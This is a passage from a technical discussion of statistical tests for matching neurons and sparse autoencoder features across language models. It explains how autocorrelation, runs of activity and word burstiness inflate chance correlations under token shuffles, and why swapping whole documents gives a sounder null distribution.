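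Researchers who sample their text as many separate sequences have some protection against this. If the sequences are independent and each is $L$ tokens long, all products at lags of $L$ or more are zero. The weighted sum over the remaining lags can't exceed $L$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \le \frac{L}{n}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} \ge \frac{n}{L}.$$

In the worst case, each sequence counts as one observation. This bound assumes that neither unit's average activation depends on token position, because a shared dependence on position creates a correlation that adding more text does not remove.

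Units can come close to this bound without staying active for long. Suppose a topic unit is silent in 95 percent of sequences and active at a random fifth of the tokens in the other 5 percent. Its active stretches average only 1.25 tokens, but its autocorrelation is 0.19 at every lag within a sequence. This is because if the unit is active at one token, the sequence is about its topic, and the unit is more likely to be active at any other token. If a second unit has the same statistics but an unrelated topic, the variance of their chance correlation in sequences of 1,000 tokens is about 38 times the variance under a shuffle, and the standard deviation is about 6 times as large. Checking only neighbouring tokens or the length of active stretches would miss most of this increase.

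### Measured autocorrelation in language models

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how long activations stay similar in Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using text from WikiText and the Pile. For each layer, they subtracted the mean over samples at each position, then compared the activation vector at the last token of each of 500 samples with the vector a given number of tokens earlier. The resulting similarity is an autocorrelation for the whole layer. Summing it over all lags gives the integrated autocorrelation.

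Cagnetta and Acevedo found more autocorrelation in the deeper layers of every model. In the shallowest layers it fell away within a few tokens, but in the deepest it levelled off at a plateau that lasted for the whole sample. When they shuffled the token positions within each sample, the decay with distance disappeared but the plateau remained, so the plateau depends on how often features are active in a sample, not on where. Subtracting each sample's mean activation removed the plateau. The remaining autocorrelation, which is due to token order, grew over roughly the first half of the network and then flattened.

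Both components inflate chance correlations, and shuffling tokens across the whole text destroys both. Shuffling within each sample destroys only the dependence on order and keeps the plateau, so it would be a stricter test than the whole-text shuffle for units like the topic unit above.

The variance formula needs the autocorrelations of two particular units, so the layer measurements can't simply be put into it. A layer's autocorrelation is a variance-weighted average over the coordinates of its activation vector. This average can be low even if some units' activations change very slowly, and chance correlations between such units have the widest spread.

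Measurements of individual sparse autoencoder features are closer to what the formula requires. For each of the 1,000 most active features in each layer, Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the average number of consecutive tokens the feature stayed active. In Gemma 2 2B on the Pile, the mean over features rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network. After a shuffle within samples, it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 at every depth. The shuffle leaves each feature's frequency unchanged, so the longer stretches come from the order of the text.

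If the length of a stretch follows a geometric distribution, a mean of 1.8 tokens corresponds to a lag-one autocorrelation of about 0.4, which widens the spread of chance correlations between two such features by roughly 20 percent. But some features average tens of tokens per stretch. An uncommon feature that stays on for ten tokens at a time has a lag-one autocorrelation near 0.9, and the chance correlation between two of those has the ninefold variance of the worked example. These estimates leave out the plateau and depend on how one treats brief gaps. For a typical feature, 5 to 11 percent of active stretches are followed by a single inactive token before the feature comes back on. Bridging these gaps raised the mean length of a stretch by 10 to 44 percent, depending on the layer.

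The most active features may not be typical of the rest. Cagnetta and Acevedo excluded rarer features because they had too few active stretches for a stable average. A rare unit's effective sample size is hard to estimate for the same reason.

The layer and feature measurements agree. Across the layers of a model, the mean length of a stretch correlated with the integrated autocorrelation at 0.53 to 0.96, once each sample's mean had been subtracted. An ablation experiment supports the idea that persistent features carry some of the autocorrelation. Cagnetta and Acevedo selected long active stretches and subtracted one persistent feature's direction from the activations during each stretch, except at its last token. The autocorrelation with that last token fell by 3 to 13 percent, compared with at most 0.7 percent when they removed a control feature that was active at the start but did not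 persist. Part of this gap may be due to the features' size rather than their persistence, because in Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, where they checked, the persistent features accounted for about four times as much of the activation's squared length as the control features.

In a smaller experiment that suggests why depth matters, Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-block transformer on artificial 32-token sentences, generated by fixed rules from a tree of hidden symbols. Each symbol near the bottom of the tree governs two tokens, and higher symbols govern longer stretches. In the fourth layer, the autocorrelation fell in steps at lags of 2, 4 and 8 tokens, where the stretches governed by particular symbols ended. Activations in the deeper layers of a real model may change more slowly for a similar reason, if those layers represent the subject of a passage while early layers represent its words.

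The same network's activations were autocorrelated even before training. Its attention layers initially averaged almost evenly over all previous tokens, so any two positions shared much of their input. The autocorrelation was the same at every lag and rose from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth. Training removed this component and built up the steps. Chance correlations in an untrained network therefore reflect a different time structure from those in a trained one, which is another reason not to use them as the null distribution for trained units.

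### Slow features by design

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured each feature's persistence in one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. After a feature became active, they tracked how far the model's activation vector still pointed along that feature's direction at later tokens. A score of 1 means the vector keeps all of its initial rise along that direction, and 0 means it is back to its usual level. They compared ordinary Pile documents with "shuffled" documents made by joining sentences from different sources. This disturbs the text much less than a token shuffle, because the words inside each sentence stay in order.

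Feature persistence decayed more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones, in both models and for both types of sparse autoencoder that Luo and colleagues trained. Some of this persistence therefore comes from the document's continuity across sentences. Past activations also helped to reconstruct later activation vectors in natural documents, but not when the past activations came from the shuffled documents. The rate of decay varied widely between features, which is another reason not to apply one correction to all pairs.

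Luo and colleagues then built a sparse autoencoder that makes this memory explicit. Each feature has a state $h_t$, which mixes its previous state with its new activation $a_t$:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,a_t.$$

Training sets $\lambda$ separately for each feature, up to a maximum of 0.999. Most features end up fast, and a few end up slow. The averaging itself creates autocorrelation, which matters when comparing two such autoencoders. Even if the activations $a_t$ were independent from token to token, the states would have a lag-one autocorrelation of $\lambda$. For two unrelated features with $\lambda=0.99$, the variance of the chance correlation would be about 100 times what it is under the shuffle. Comparing the activations $a_t$ instead of the states would avoid the autocorrelation from averaging, but not the autocorrelation from the text.

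In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assigned 20 percent of the features to a high-level group and trained the autoencoder to give this group similar activations at adjacent tokens. They measured smoothness as each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation vector, so lower scores mean smoother features. In Pythia-160M, the score was 0.09 for the high-level features and 0.17 for the rest, compared with 0.13 for a standard autoencoder. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding scores were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.13. These scores can't be converted into an effective sample size because they measure the largest jump rather than autocorrelation. They do suggest that a token shuffle would let more chance correlations pass in the high-level group than in the rest. A researcher who compared how many features pass in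 each group could mistake this for a difference in universality.

Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts into one input and plotted the most active features. Most switched at the boundaries, but some stayed active in later, unrelated passages. Packing several documents into one context window, a common way to save computation, may therefore let autocorrelation cross document boundaries. In that case, the safe value for $L$ in the bound above is the length of the whole window.

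### The same error in brain and behavioural data

Afyouni and colleagues used brain imaging to test directly how many false matches autocorrelation can cause. They correlated the activity of one brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in another person. The two people were scanned separately and at rest, so any correlation between them should be accidental. About 6 regions should have passed by chance at the 5 percent level. Forty passed a test that treated successive measurements as independent, and 3 passed after a correction for autocorrelation.

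The correction was much larger for some regions than for others. One region in the second person's brain had almost no autocorrelation, and its score hardly changed. Another was strongly autocorrelated, and its apparently significant correlation disappeared. Afyouni and colleagues therefore argue against the single whole-brain correction used in earlier studies. A single correction for all units of a language model would likewise be too weak for pairs of slow units and too strict for pairs of fast ones.

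Research on rhythmic attention shows how a shuffle test can give misleading results across a whole field. In a typical experiment, a cue flashes and a faint target appears after a variable delay. Researchers calculate the average accuracy at each delay and look for peaks in the frequency spectrum of the resulting curve, which they interpret as attention switching between objects several times a second. To test a peak, they shuffle the data in time and recompute the spectrum. Shuffling removes all temporal structure, so an irregular drift in accuracy can produce a significant peak as easily as a rhythm can.

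In simulations where accuracy followed a random walk with no rhythm, one widely used version of the test found a significant rhythm in more than 40 percent of experiments. A reanalysis of four published studies covered 23 accuracy curves, 11 of which had originally shown significant rhythms. None of the 23 was significant under either of two tests that allow for autocorrelation. The rhythms may still be real, because these stricter tests miss many weak or slow oscillations. Replacing the shuffle with a model of autocorrelation also doesn't always prevent false positives. One of the two tests generated its surrogates from a fitted AR(1) process, and its false positive rate rose to 22 percent when the simulated recordings were twice as long.

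Autocorrelation can also produce false evidence of prediction. Studies that compare language models with brains often fit a regression from a model's activations to recorded brain activity, then score it on held-out data. Suppose a researcher chooses the held-out moments at random, and the brain signal's autocorrelation is 0.9 at lag one and decays geometrically. Most held-out moments then have a training moment immediately before and after them, and the best linear prediction from those two neighbours alone correlates at 0.95 with the true value.

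A regression can exploit this autocorrelation without any information about language if its inputs vary slowly and differ from one part of the recording to another. Language model activations meet both conditions, so a high score on randomly split data is weak evidence that the model and the brain represent the same things. Holding out whole stories or long continuous stretches removes most of this effect, for the same reason that documents are safer units to permute than tokens.

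### Using the formula on millions of pairs

Applying the variance formula to every pair of units takes little compute and requires only each unit's autocorrelations up to some maximum lag $K$. If each model's autocorrelations are stored in a matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each lag, a single matrix product gives $\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_i(k)\rho_j(k)$ for all pairs. Doubling this sum and adding 1 gives the inflation factor. With 1,000 lags and 10 million tokens, the product takes a ten-thousandth of the arithmetic needed to compute the correlations.

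Choosing $K$ is harder because estimated autocorrelations never settle exactly at zero, and the sum of thousands of noisy products can outweigh the real ones. Afyouni and colleagues review several remedies, such as ignoring lags beyond a fifth of the sequence or gradually shrinking the estimates towards zero. Their own method stops at the first lag where the autocorrelation is no longer significant. This would be risky for a unit with a low plateau, where many small terms add up to a large total. The estimated variance can also be negative, in which case *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses $1/n$, the value for data without autocorrelation. This choice is lenient for a slow unit.

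Even with perfect estimates, the formula gives only the variance of the chance correlation for one pair of unrelated units. It doesn't give the shape of the null distribution or the dependence between candidates, which both affect the best match. Surrogates that keep each sequence's autocorrelation can reproduce all three, so the formula is better for checking whether a token shuffle is badly wrong than for replacing the shuffle.

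### When the error changes the conclusion

Autocorrelation makes little difference when the correlation threshold is 0.5 and there are millions of tokens. With 10 million tokens in independent sequences of 1,000, the worst case is that every unit keeps one value throughout each sequence. The effective sample size is then 10,000, and the standard deviation of chance correlations is 0.01, about 30 times its value under the shuffle. The highest correlation among 98,304 unrelated candidates would still typically be only 0.04. With 100 million tokens, as in the original GPT-2 study, it would be about 0.014. Slow variation alone therefore can't explain the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues counted as universal.

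The conclusion changes for a small sample. A researcher with 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each has 100,000 tokens but may have only 100 effective observations for the slowest units. The best chance match among 98,304 candidates is then about 0.4, but a token shuffle would give an estimate of about 0.014. A match at 0.3 would look overwhelming under the shuffle, even though it is weaker than the best match expected by chance.

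Lower correlation thresholds require much more data. Keeping the typical best chance match below 0.1 takes an effective sample size of at least about 1,850. Keeping it below 0.01 takes about 185,000, which 10 million tokens in sequences of 1,000 can't guarantee. Studies that set no minimum correlation, and accept any match that beats the shuffled surrogates, are the most exposed to chance matches.

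The number of mutual best matches, which Dravid and colleagues count, depends only on how the correlations rank. Autocorrelation can change that ranking because in practice it widens the spread of chance correlations more for some pairs of units than for others. If it widened the spread by the same factor for every pair, the ranking and the expected number of chance matches would stay the same. Because the widening is unequal, slow units would take more than their share of the best matches. This could raise or lower the number of mutual pairs, and the variance formula doesn't determine which. Finding out would require running the whole matching procedure on a null that preserves autocorrelation.

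Rare units remain a problem even in a long text, because the formula gives only a variance and their null distributions are heavily skewed.

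## Sparse units that fire in runs

When two units are rarely active, a chance correlation between them depends mainly on the number of tokens at which both happen to be active. The variance formula gives the spread of this count but not how often it gets very large, and a search for the best match selects pairs with very large counts. When units are active in runs of consecutive tokens, a token shuffle underestimates the chance of a large count by far more than it underestimates the variance.

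### Shared tokens without runs

Suppose one unit is active at $m_A$ of $n$ tokens and the other at $m_B$. A shuffle scatters the second unit's active tokens, with every arrangement equally likely. The chance that exactly $k$ of them land where the first unit is active is

$$P(K=k) = \frac{\binom{m_A}{k}\binom{n-m_A}{m_B-k}}{\binom{n}{m_B}},$$

which is the hypergeometric distribution. The numerator counts the arrangements with $k$ shared tokens, and the denominator counts all arrangements. If both units are rare, each scattered token has only a small chance, $m_A/n$, of landing on one of the first unit's active tokens, and one hit hardly changes the chance of the next. The count is then nearly Poisson:

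$$P(K=k) \approx e^{-\mu}\,\frac{\mu^k}{k!}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_A m_B}{n}.$$

If two unrelated units are each active at 100 of 100,000 tokens, their expected overlap $\mu$ is 0.1 tokens. The chance that they share one token is about 0.09, two tokens 0.0045, and three or more 0.00015. Each shared token adds about 0.01 to the correlation. If a unit has 16,000 such candidates, about two of them share at least three tokens with it, so its highest correlation in a shuffled copy is typically about 0.03.

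### One coincidence, ten shared tokens

Now let each unit's 100 active tokens form 10 runs of 10, with the runs starting at random positions. There are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pick one run from each unit. For any such pair, hold one run fixed and let the other start anywhere in the text:

1. The runs share at least one token for 19 of the 100,000 starting positions. Over 100 pairs of runs, that is a chance of about 0.019.
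2. They share at least three tokens for 15 starting positions, a chance of about 0.015.
3. They share all ten tokens for one starting position, a chance of about 0.001.

The expected overlap is still 0.1 tokens. Two runs overlap at 19 relative positions, and the overlaps rise from 1 token to 10 and fall back to 1, which adds up to 100. The 100 pairs of runs therefore give 100 × 100 / 100,000 = 0.1. Runs make the two units five times less likely to share any token, but a hundred times more likely to share at least three.

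| Length of each run | Runs per unit | Chance of sharing any token | Chance of sharing 3 or more | Chance that two whole runs coincide | Correlation if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.095 | 0.00015 | 0.095 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.0015 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.035 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.00025 | 0.2 |

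With runs of ten and 16,000 independent candidates, about 16 candidates would reach a correlation near 0.1 by accident. In a shuffled copy, the chance that a given pair shares ten or more tokens is about $10^{-17}$, so the best match in the real data would beat every surrogate. If some candidates are near-copies of one another, the average is still 16, but some units would have many accidental matches and others none.

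Correcting the variance for autocorrelation does not solve this. For these runs, the true variance is 6.7 times the variance under the shuffle, so the standard deviation of the chance correlation is about 0.008. A correlation of 0.1 is still 12 standard deviations above zero, which would almost never occur under a normal approximation but occurs by chance in one pair in a thousand.

If two units each have $R$ runs of equal length, the chance that a run in one coincides completely with a run in the other is about $R^2/n$, and the resulting correlation is about $1/R$, however long the runs are. The number of runs therefore indicates how much evidence a unit provides better than the number of active tokens does. *SharedSAE*, which trains one dictionary of features for four language models, also matches features from separately trained autoencoders as a control, and requires each feature to be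 active at least 10 times in a window of 100,000 tokens. Those ten active tokens could be a single run. If all 32,768 candidates had only one such run, such a feature would have three or four accidental matches with a correlation of 0.5 or above. Most features are active more often than this, but requiring a minimum number of separate runs would be a safer filter.

Even short runs matter, since runs of two make an overlap of three tokens ten times more likely. The length of rare units' runs is an open question. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured runs in Gemma 2 2B, but for features that were active on an average of 3 to 7 percent of tokens in each layer, compared with 0.1 percent in this example. Shuffling across the whole corpus removes any runs. After the shuffle, the mean run length agreed with $1/(1-f)$, the value for a feature that is active independently on a fraction $f$ of tokens.

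### Words that cluster in documents

Active tokens can cluster without being adjacent. A rare word that appears once in a document is likely to appear again, a tendency called burstiness. *Beyond word frequency* (Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter, 2009) measured it in about 200 million words from an online discussion group on evolution and creationism. "Theory" and "also" were equally common, with an average of about 820 words between uses, but "theory" was much more clustered. According to the fitted curves, about 43 percent of the gaps between uses of "theory" are at most 100 words long, compared with 16 percent for "also". If the words were in random order, the share would be 11 percent for both.

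Altmann and colleagues analysed 2,128 words and found that a word's burstiness depended more on its type of meaning than on its frequency. Names such as "Darwin" clustered the most, and words such as "hence" and "the" clustered the least. Two units that fire equally often can therefore need different nulls if one responds to a name and the other to a connective.

Clustering within a document can be as damaging as runs. If the 100,000 tokens are split into 100 documents of 1,000 tokens, and each unit's 100 active tokens are scattered through one document, two unrelated units have a 1 in 100 chance of sharing a document. When they do, they share about 10 active tokens and correlate at about 0.1. About 160 of 16,000 candidates would share a given unit's document, even though only about a fifth of the active tokens have an active neighbour. The overlap follows a mixture of Poisson distributions,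 with a mean of 10 for pairs that share a document and 0 for the rest. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) credits Church and Gale (1995) and Katz (1996) with early descriptions of word burstiness using such mixtures. It also recommends a minimum number of occurrences when selecting words by burstiness, because very infrequent words can score highly too.

Units that respond to a kind of meaning rather than a single word also fire in bursts. In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) replaced each word of a text with a fixed vector and found the 20 directions along which the vectors vary most. They then marked the words in the top 5 percent along each direction, which makes each direction something like a sparse on-off unit. To measure burstiness, they divided the standard deviation of the gaps between marked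 words by the mean gap. For independent events at rate $p$, this ratio is $\sqrt{1-p}$, or 0.975 for $p = 0.05$. In *War and Peace*, it reached 2.019 for a direction associated with physical action, whose marked words are concentrated in the battle and campaign chapters. After a word shuffle, it was 0.973.

The original was burstier than its shuffled copies for all 20 directions in all 28 texts. Degli Esposti and Montemurro also tried a less destructive surrogate, which rearranged the words but kept the long-range correlations in their frequency ranks. For the same direction in *War and Peace*, the ratio was only 0.988. So preserving the autocorrelation of a general property of the text, such as word frequency, does not preserve the bursts of a particular unit.

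### Tokens at which many features are active

The patterns described so far occur within a single unit's sequence, and a joint token shuffle destroys them. The shuffle preserves patterns across the units of one model because it moves each row as a whole.

A fixed number of active features per token is one such pattern. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained most of their autoencoders with TopK, which keeps the 64 largest of 16,384 features at every token and sets the rest to zero. A joint shuffle leaves exactly 64 active features in every row, while shuffling each feature separately would leave 64 only on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.

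The fixed number also constrains the overlaps. Let $c_A(t)$ and $c_B(t)$ be the numbers of active features at token $t$ in the two models. The overlaps of all pairs of features add up to

$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} c_A(t)\,c_B(t).$$

If both models always have 64 active features, this total is $64^2 n$ for the real data and for every joint shuffle. Real matches can therefore increase the overlap in some pairs only by reducing it in others.

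Other sparsity rules let the number of active features vary between tokens. BatchTopK fixes the total over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. Both models may activate many features at the same tokens, perhaps because those tokens are unusual or carry a lot of information. A joint shuffle keeps each model's rows intact but no longer pairs one model's rows with many active features with the other's. Suppose the number of active features per token averages 64 in both models, with a standard deviation of 32, and the two models' counts correlate at 0.8. The average pair of features shares 20 percent more tokens on the real text than after a shuffle. For features active at 0.4 percent of tokens, this adds only about 0.0008 to the correlation, but with 10 million tokens that is 2.5 of the shuffle's standard deviations. Unlike correlation from an accidental overlap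 of runs, this excess does not shrink as the text gets longer.

The first token of a sequence is an extreme case because many units respond to it whatever the text. Cagnetta and Acevedo disregard the drop in their autocorrelation curves at lags that reach this token because its activations are so unusual. Ten million tokens cut into sequences of 1,000 contain 10,000 first tokens. All of them coincide in the two models on the real text, but only about 10 do after a joint shuffle. Units that share only a response to first tokens would therefore look like strong matches. Leaving those tokens out of the correlation prevents this, but it does not help with units that track later positions.

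### Comparing units with equally rare ones

A joint shuffle keeps every unit's firing frequency, but a researcher who pools all units' surrogate scores into one null distribution loses that advantage. Gerasimov and colleagues report realistic frequencies. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer from different random seeds, and called a feature stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs contained a feature with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. Stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 percent.

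In 100,000 tokens, a typical stable feature is active on 440 and a typical unstable one on 180. Suppose each has 16,384 unrelated candidates in another model, all as rare as itself. In a shuffled copy, the best match typically shares 9 active tokens with the stable feature (correlation 0.016) and 4 with the unstable feature (correlation 0.020). A best match that shares 5 active tokens with the unstable feature (correlation 0.026) is unremarkable, since about 30 percent of that feature's surrogates have a best match at least as good.

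Pooling the surrogate scores of stable and unstable features makes an unstable feature's score of 0.026 look more significant than it is. About 52 percent of the features in this setting were stable and 10 percent unstable, so stable features would supply most of the surrogate scores, and their scores almost never reach 0.026. Pooling the two groups in these proportions lowers the p-value from 0.3 to just under 0.05. That error would distort any comparison of how well stable and unstable features match across models. Firing in runs widens the gap between the two groups' surrogate scores, because a rare unit has fewer runs and each chance overlap has a larger effect on its score.

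A researcher with too few surrogates to test each unit separately should therefore pool units with a similar number of runs as well as a similar frequency. *SharedSAE* uses frequency matching in a different kind of control, which leaves the tokens aligned. It sorts each model's features into ten groups of similar usage and randomly reassigns features within each group 100 times.

The matching matters because common features often coincide by chance. All four models agreed on about 59 of the 128 features active at a token in the real data, and on about 3 in the reassigned data. If all 32,768 features were equally common, even two models would agree by chance on only half a feature on average. A measure of how evenly the four models use a feature differed less between the real and reassigned data. It was 3.88 out of a possible 4 on the real data, but random reassignment also gave 3.65 because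 features of similar frequency are bound to look evenly used.

### What happens if the zeros are left out

Sparse units are silent at nearly every token. *SharedSAE* keeps these zeros when correlating two units so that tokens where only one is active count as disagreements. If two units are each active at 100 tokens and share 10 of them, they disagree at 180 tokens. Correlating only the tokens where both are active would ignore all 180.

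Dropping the zeros also produces very large correlations by chance. In the example without runs, about 70 of the 16,000 candidates share exactly two tokens with a given unit. A correlation over two points is always 1 or −1 unless one of the units has the same value at both, so about half of these unrelated candidates, or 35, would appear to match perfectly. Applying the same rule to the surrogates would not fix this, because they would contain about as many perfect matches, and a real match could not be distinguished from chance.

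Leaving out only the tokens at which both units are silent causes a different problem, because the correlation then no longer reflects how rare both units are. For two on-off units that are each active at $m$ tokens and share $k$, the correlation over the remaining tokens is exactly $k/m - 1$. Two units that share half their active tokens would have a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5.

Keeping the zeros can inflate the correlation between two models when their zeros aren't selected independently. *SharedSAE* can select the active features at each token by a joint vote of all four models, which gives every model nearly the same zeros. With the joint vote, the median correlation of a feature between models was 0.90, compared with 0.79 when each model selected its own features. For SPARC, an earlier method for training a shared dictionary, the same change lowered the median from 0.94 to zero.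 A token shuffle would not reveal this inflation, because it breaks the shared selection along with everything else that aligns the two models. A correlation between two models can count as evidence of a match only if each model's active features are selected without access to the other model.

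## Giving the two models different documents

When units fire in runs or follow a topic, a null has to move text in pieces large enough to contain those patterns, and the document is the natural choice. A document swap pairs the first model's activations on document $i$ with the second model's activations on document $p(i)$, where $p$ is a random permutation of the documents, and keeps the tokens inside each document in order.

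Suppose there are $D$ documents of $L$ tokens each. Let $a_{d,t}$ and $b_{d,t}$ be the two units' activations at token $t$ of document $d$, standardized over the whole text. The correlation in one surrogate is

$$r_p = \frac{1}{DL}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{L} a_{d,t}\, b_{p(d),t}.$$

If the activations are stored, neither model has to be run again, because each surrogate only changes how the second model's documents are paired with the first's. Storage can be a problem, since 98,304 neurons over 10 million tokens take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per value. The alternative is to run the second model on the same documents in a different order. Every surrogate uses each document once, so the units' means and standard deviations don't change. All the second model's units are reordered in the same way, as in a joint token shuffle.

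A random permutation leaves one document in place on average, however many documents there are. The exact permutation test requires the set of permutations to form a group, and it no longer does if those that leave a document in place are excluded. With thousands of documents, one true pair hardly affects a surrogate anyway.

### What the swap keeps

| Property | Token shuffle | Document swap |
|---|---|---|
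| Values and sparsity | Kept | Kept |
| Autocorrelation | Destroyed | Kept within documents |
| Co-activation | Kept if all units move together | Kept if all units move together |
| Position | Destroyed | Kept if all documents start at the same position |
| Word identity | Agreement between models destroyed | Agreement destroyed, except for words tied to a position |
| Topic | Agreement destroyed | Each document keeps its topic, but the two models' topics no longer agree |
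| Alignment | Destroyed | Destroyed |

The swap reproduces accidental matches that the token shuffle misses. In the earlier example with 100 documents, each unit's 100 active tokens were scattered through a single document, and about 160 of the 16,000 unrelated candidates were active in the same document as a given unit. The best of those 160 typically correlates with the unit at about 0.17. A swap pairs the unit's document with a different one, in which about 160 other candidates are active, so the best match in a surrogate is also about 0.17, compared with about 0.03 after a token shuffle.

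A match that exceeds the document-swap null may still reflect only a shared topic. For example, two units might be active only in medical documents, which make up 5 percent of the text, and each at its own random fifth of the tokens there. The units are independent within a medical document, but they correlate at 0.19 over the whole text. With 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, the swap null has a standard deviation of about 0.002, six times that of the token shuffle. The pair's correlation is still about 100 standard deviations above zero.

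This limit is more serious when the test searches for each unit's best match in the other model. The null hypothesis is then that the unit is unrelated to every unit in the other model. That is hardly ever true of a unit that responds to text, because the other model's units together represent most of what a document contains. With enough documents, nearly every unit should pass the test. A small p-value then shows only that the other model has some related unit, and the size of the correlation shows how closely the two are related.

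### When documents are exchangeable

The argument for the test has three steps:

1. The documents are independent draws from one source, so every order of them is equally likely.
2. Each model reads each document separately. A document's block of activations therefore depends only on that document, and the blocks are exchangeable whatever the autocorrelation inside them.
3. Under the null hypothesis, one unit's blocks are independent of the other's. Pairing them differently leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the surrogates.

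It is enough for one model's blocks to be exchangeable, because reordering both models' documents together does not change the correlation.

Near-duplicates break the first step. Suppose 50 of 10,000 documents are copies of one software licence, and two unrelated units happen to be active only at the same single token of it. Their correlation on the real data is 1. A swap pairs an average of only 0.25 copies with themselves or another copy, and each such pair adds 0.02 to the correlation. Practically every surrogate correlation is therefore near zero, and the test treats one coincidence as 50 independent ones. Removing duplicates before running the models solves this.

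The test remains valid when the corpus mixes genres, because independent draws from a mixture of code, fiction and news are still exchangeable, as are fixed numbers of each in random order. But a small p-value may then show only that two units prefer the same genre. The corpus used in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, which connects several language models through a shared activation space, is 84.3 percent web text, 8.3 percent instructions, 5.3 percent programming problems and 2.1 percent school mathematics. A random swap of that corpus would pair about 72 percent of documents with one from the same dataset, but only about 5 percent of programming problems with another programming problem. Any two units that prefer code would therefore score above the null, even if one responds to brackets and the other to variable names.

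Packing several documents into one context window breaks the second step because autocorrelation can then cross document boundaries, so the researcher should swap whole windows. A long document that fills many windows causes the opposite problem. A hundred windows from the same novel are not independent draws, and treating them as independent makes the null too lenient for a unit that responds to the main character's name. Keeping one window per document avoids this but discards most of the novel.

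A document of 300 tokens cannot be paired token by token with one of 2,000. Cutting each pair to the shorter length discards data from the surrogates but not from the real score. If document lengths follow an exponential distribution, the shorter of two documents is on average half the mean length, so the surrogates contain half as many tokens. For units without autocorrelation, this widens the null by a factor of 1.4 and makes the test too strict. Cutting each pair also removes late positions more often than early ones. Cutting every document to the same length before computing anything avoids both problems, as does swapping only among documents of equal length.

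Different tokenizers add a further mismatch, so the researcher has to match the models' positions on the real documents before swapping. *One Adapter Pair per Model* keeps only sampled positions that are token boundaries in all four of its source models. At least 99.83 percent of these positions were also boundaries for each additional tokenizer tested, so adding a new model loses few of them. About 12 positions remain per document, and a swap would pair the third sampled position in one document with the third in another. Their locations within the two documents may differ by hundreds of characters, so the swap would preserve position only roughly.

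### Session permutation and trial swapping

Neuroscientists use the same procedure on recordings. Harris calls it session permutation in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, where a session is one run of an experiment. For each session, the researcher measures how well neural activity predicts the animal's behaviour, then adds up the results. The null comes from pairing each session's neural activity with the behaviour from another session. Harris simulated 1,000 experiments with slowly drifting but unrelated signals, and an ordinary significance test found a relation in every one. Session permutation gave p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as a valid test should when there is no relation.

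Harris bases this on a definition under which two time series are correlated if a relation between them holds across repeats of the experiment, not just across moments within one session. By that standard, a single long document is one observation, and two units match if a relation between them recurs in new documents.

Session permutation also does not assume stationarity. Harris gives the example of an experiment whose first trial is always from the same condition, so the time since the start of the session carries information. Documents have the same property because each has a first token. Swapping documents keeps each activation at its original position, so it works whether or not a unit's activation depends on position.

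Harris's two cautions also apply to text. The first is that if an animal's performance and the quality of the recording both decline from one session to the next, they will correlate without any direct relation. Documents collected by date, or page by page from the same websites, can drift together in the same way. The second is that sessions from different animals may differ in many respects at once, as may documents from different genres. Experimenters also often cannot find the same neurons in the next session, and can then conclude only that the population as a whole is related to behaviour. Language models avoid this third limitation because they have the same units in every document, so each one can be tested separately.

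Session permutation is limited mainly by the small number of sessions. With $n$ sessions there are $n!$ permutations, including the real pairing, so the p-value cannot be lower than $1/n!$. Harris asks for at least five sessions, which makes the lowest possible p-value 1/120, or 0.008. With four sessions it is 0.042, and with three it is 0.17. The same limit applies to trial swapping, which exchanges repeated trials instead of sessions.

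A modification called the permute-match test lowers the floor to $1/n^n$. It looks for a perfect match, in which every trial of the second variable correlates more strongly with its own partner than with any other trial of the first. To see how rarely this happens by chance, hold the first variable's trials fixed, and let $q_i$ be the probability that a random trial of the second variable correlates best with trial $i$. These probabilities add up to 1. If the second variable's trials are independent and have the same distribution, they all pick their own partners with probability

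$$q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n \le \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^n,$$

since a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Three trials can then give a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037, and four can give 0.004. If there is no perfect match, the researcher falls back on the ordinary permutation p-value. This does not count as a second chance to find an effect, because a perfect match always gives the lowest possible permutation p-value too.

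This refinement is unnecessary for language models. Ten documents have 3.6 million permutations, enough in principle to pass a Bonferroni correction for 98,304 neurons, and a researcher can easily use ten thousand documents. With that many, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of surrogates.

For rare units, however, the p-value again has a floor. Suppose two units are active only in the same one of 10,000 documents. One permutation in 10,000 leaves that document in place and reproduces the real correlation, so the p-value for the pair cannot be much below 0.0001, however many surrogates the researcher draws. If both units are active in the same two documents, both documents stay in place in about one permutation in 100 million. The number of documents in which a unit is active therefore limits how strong the evidence for a match can be, and a topic that appears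 once in the text cannot support a match at a strict threshold.

### Units that respond only to the first token

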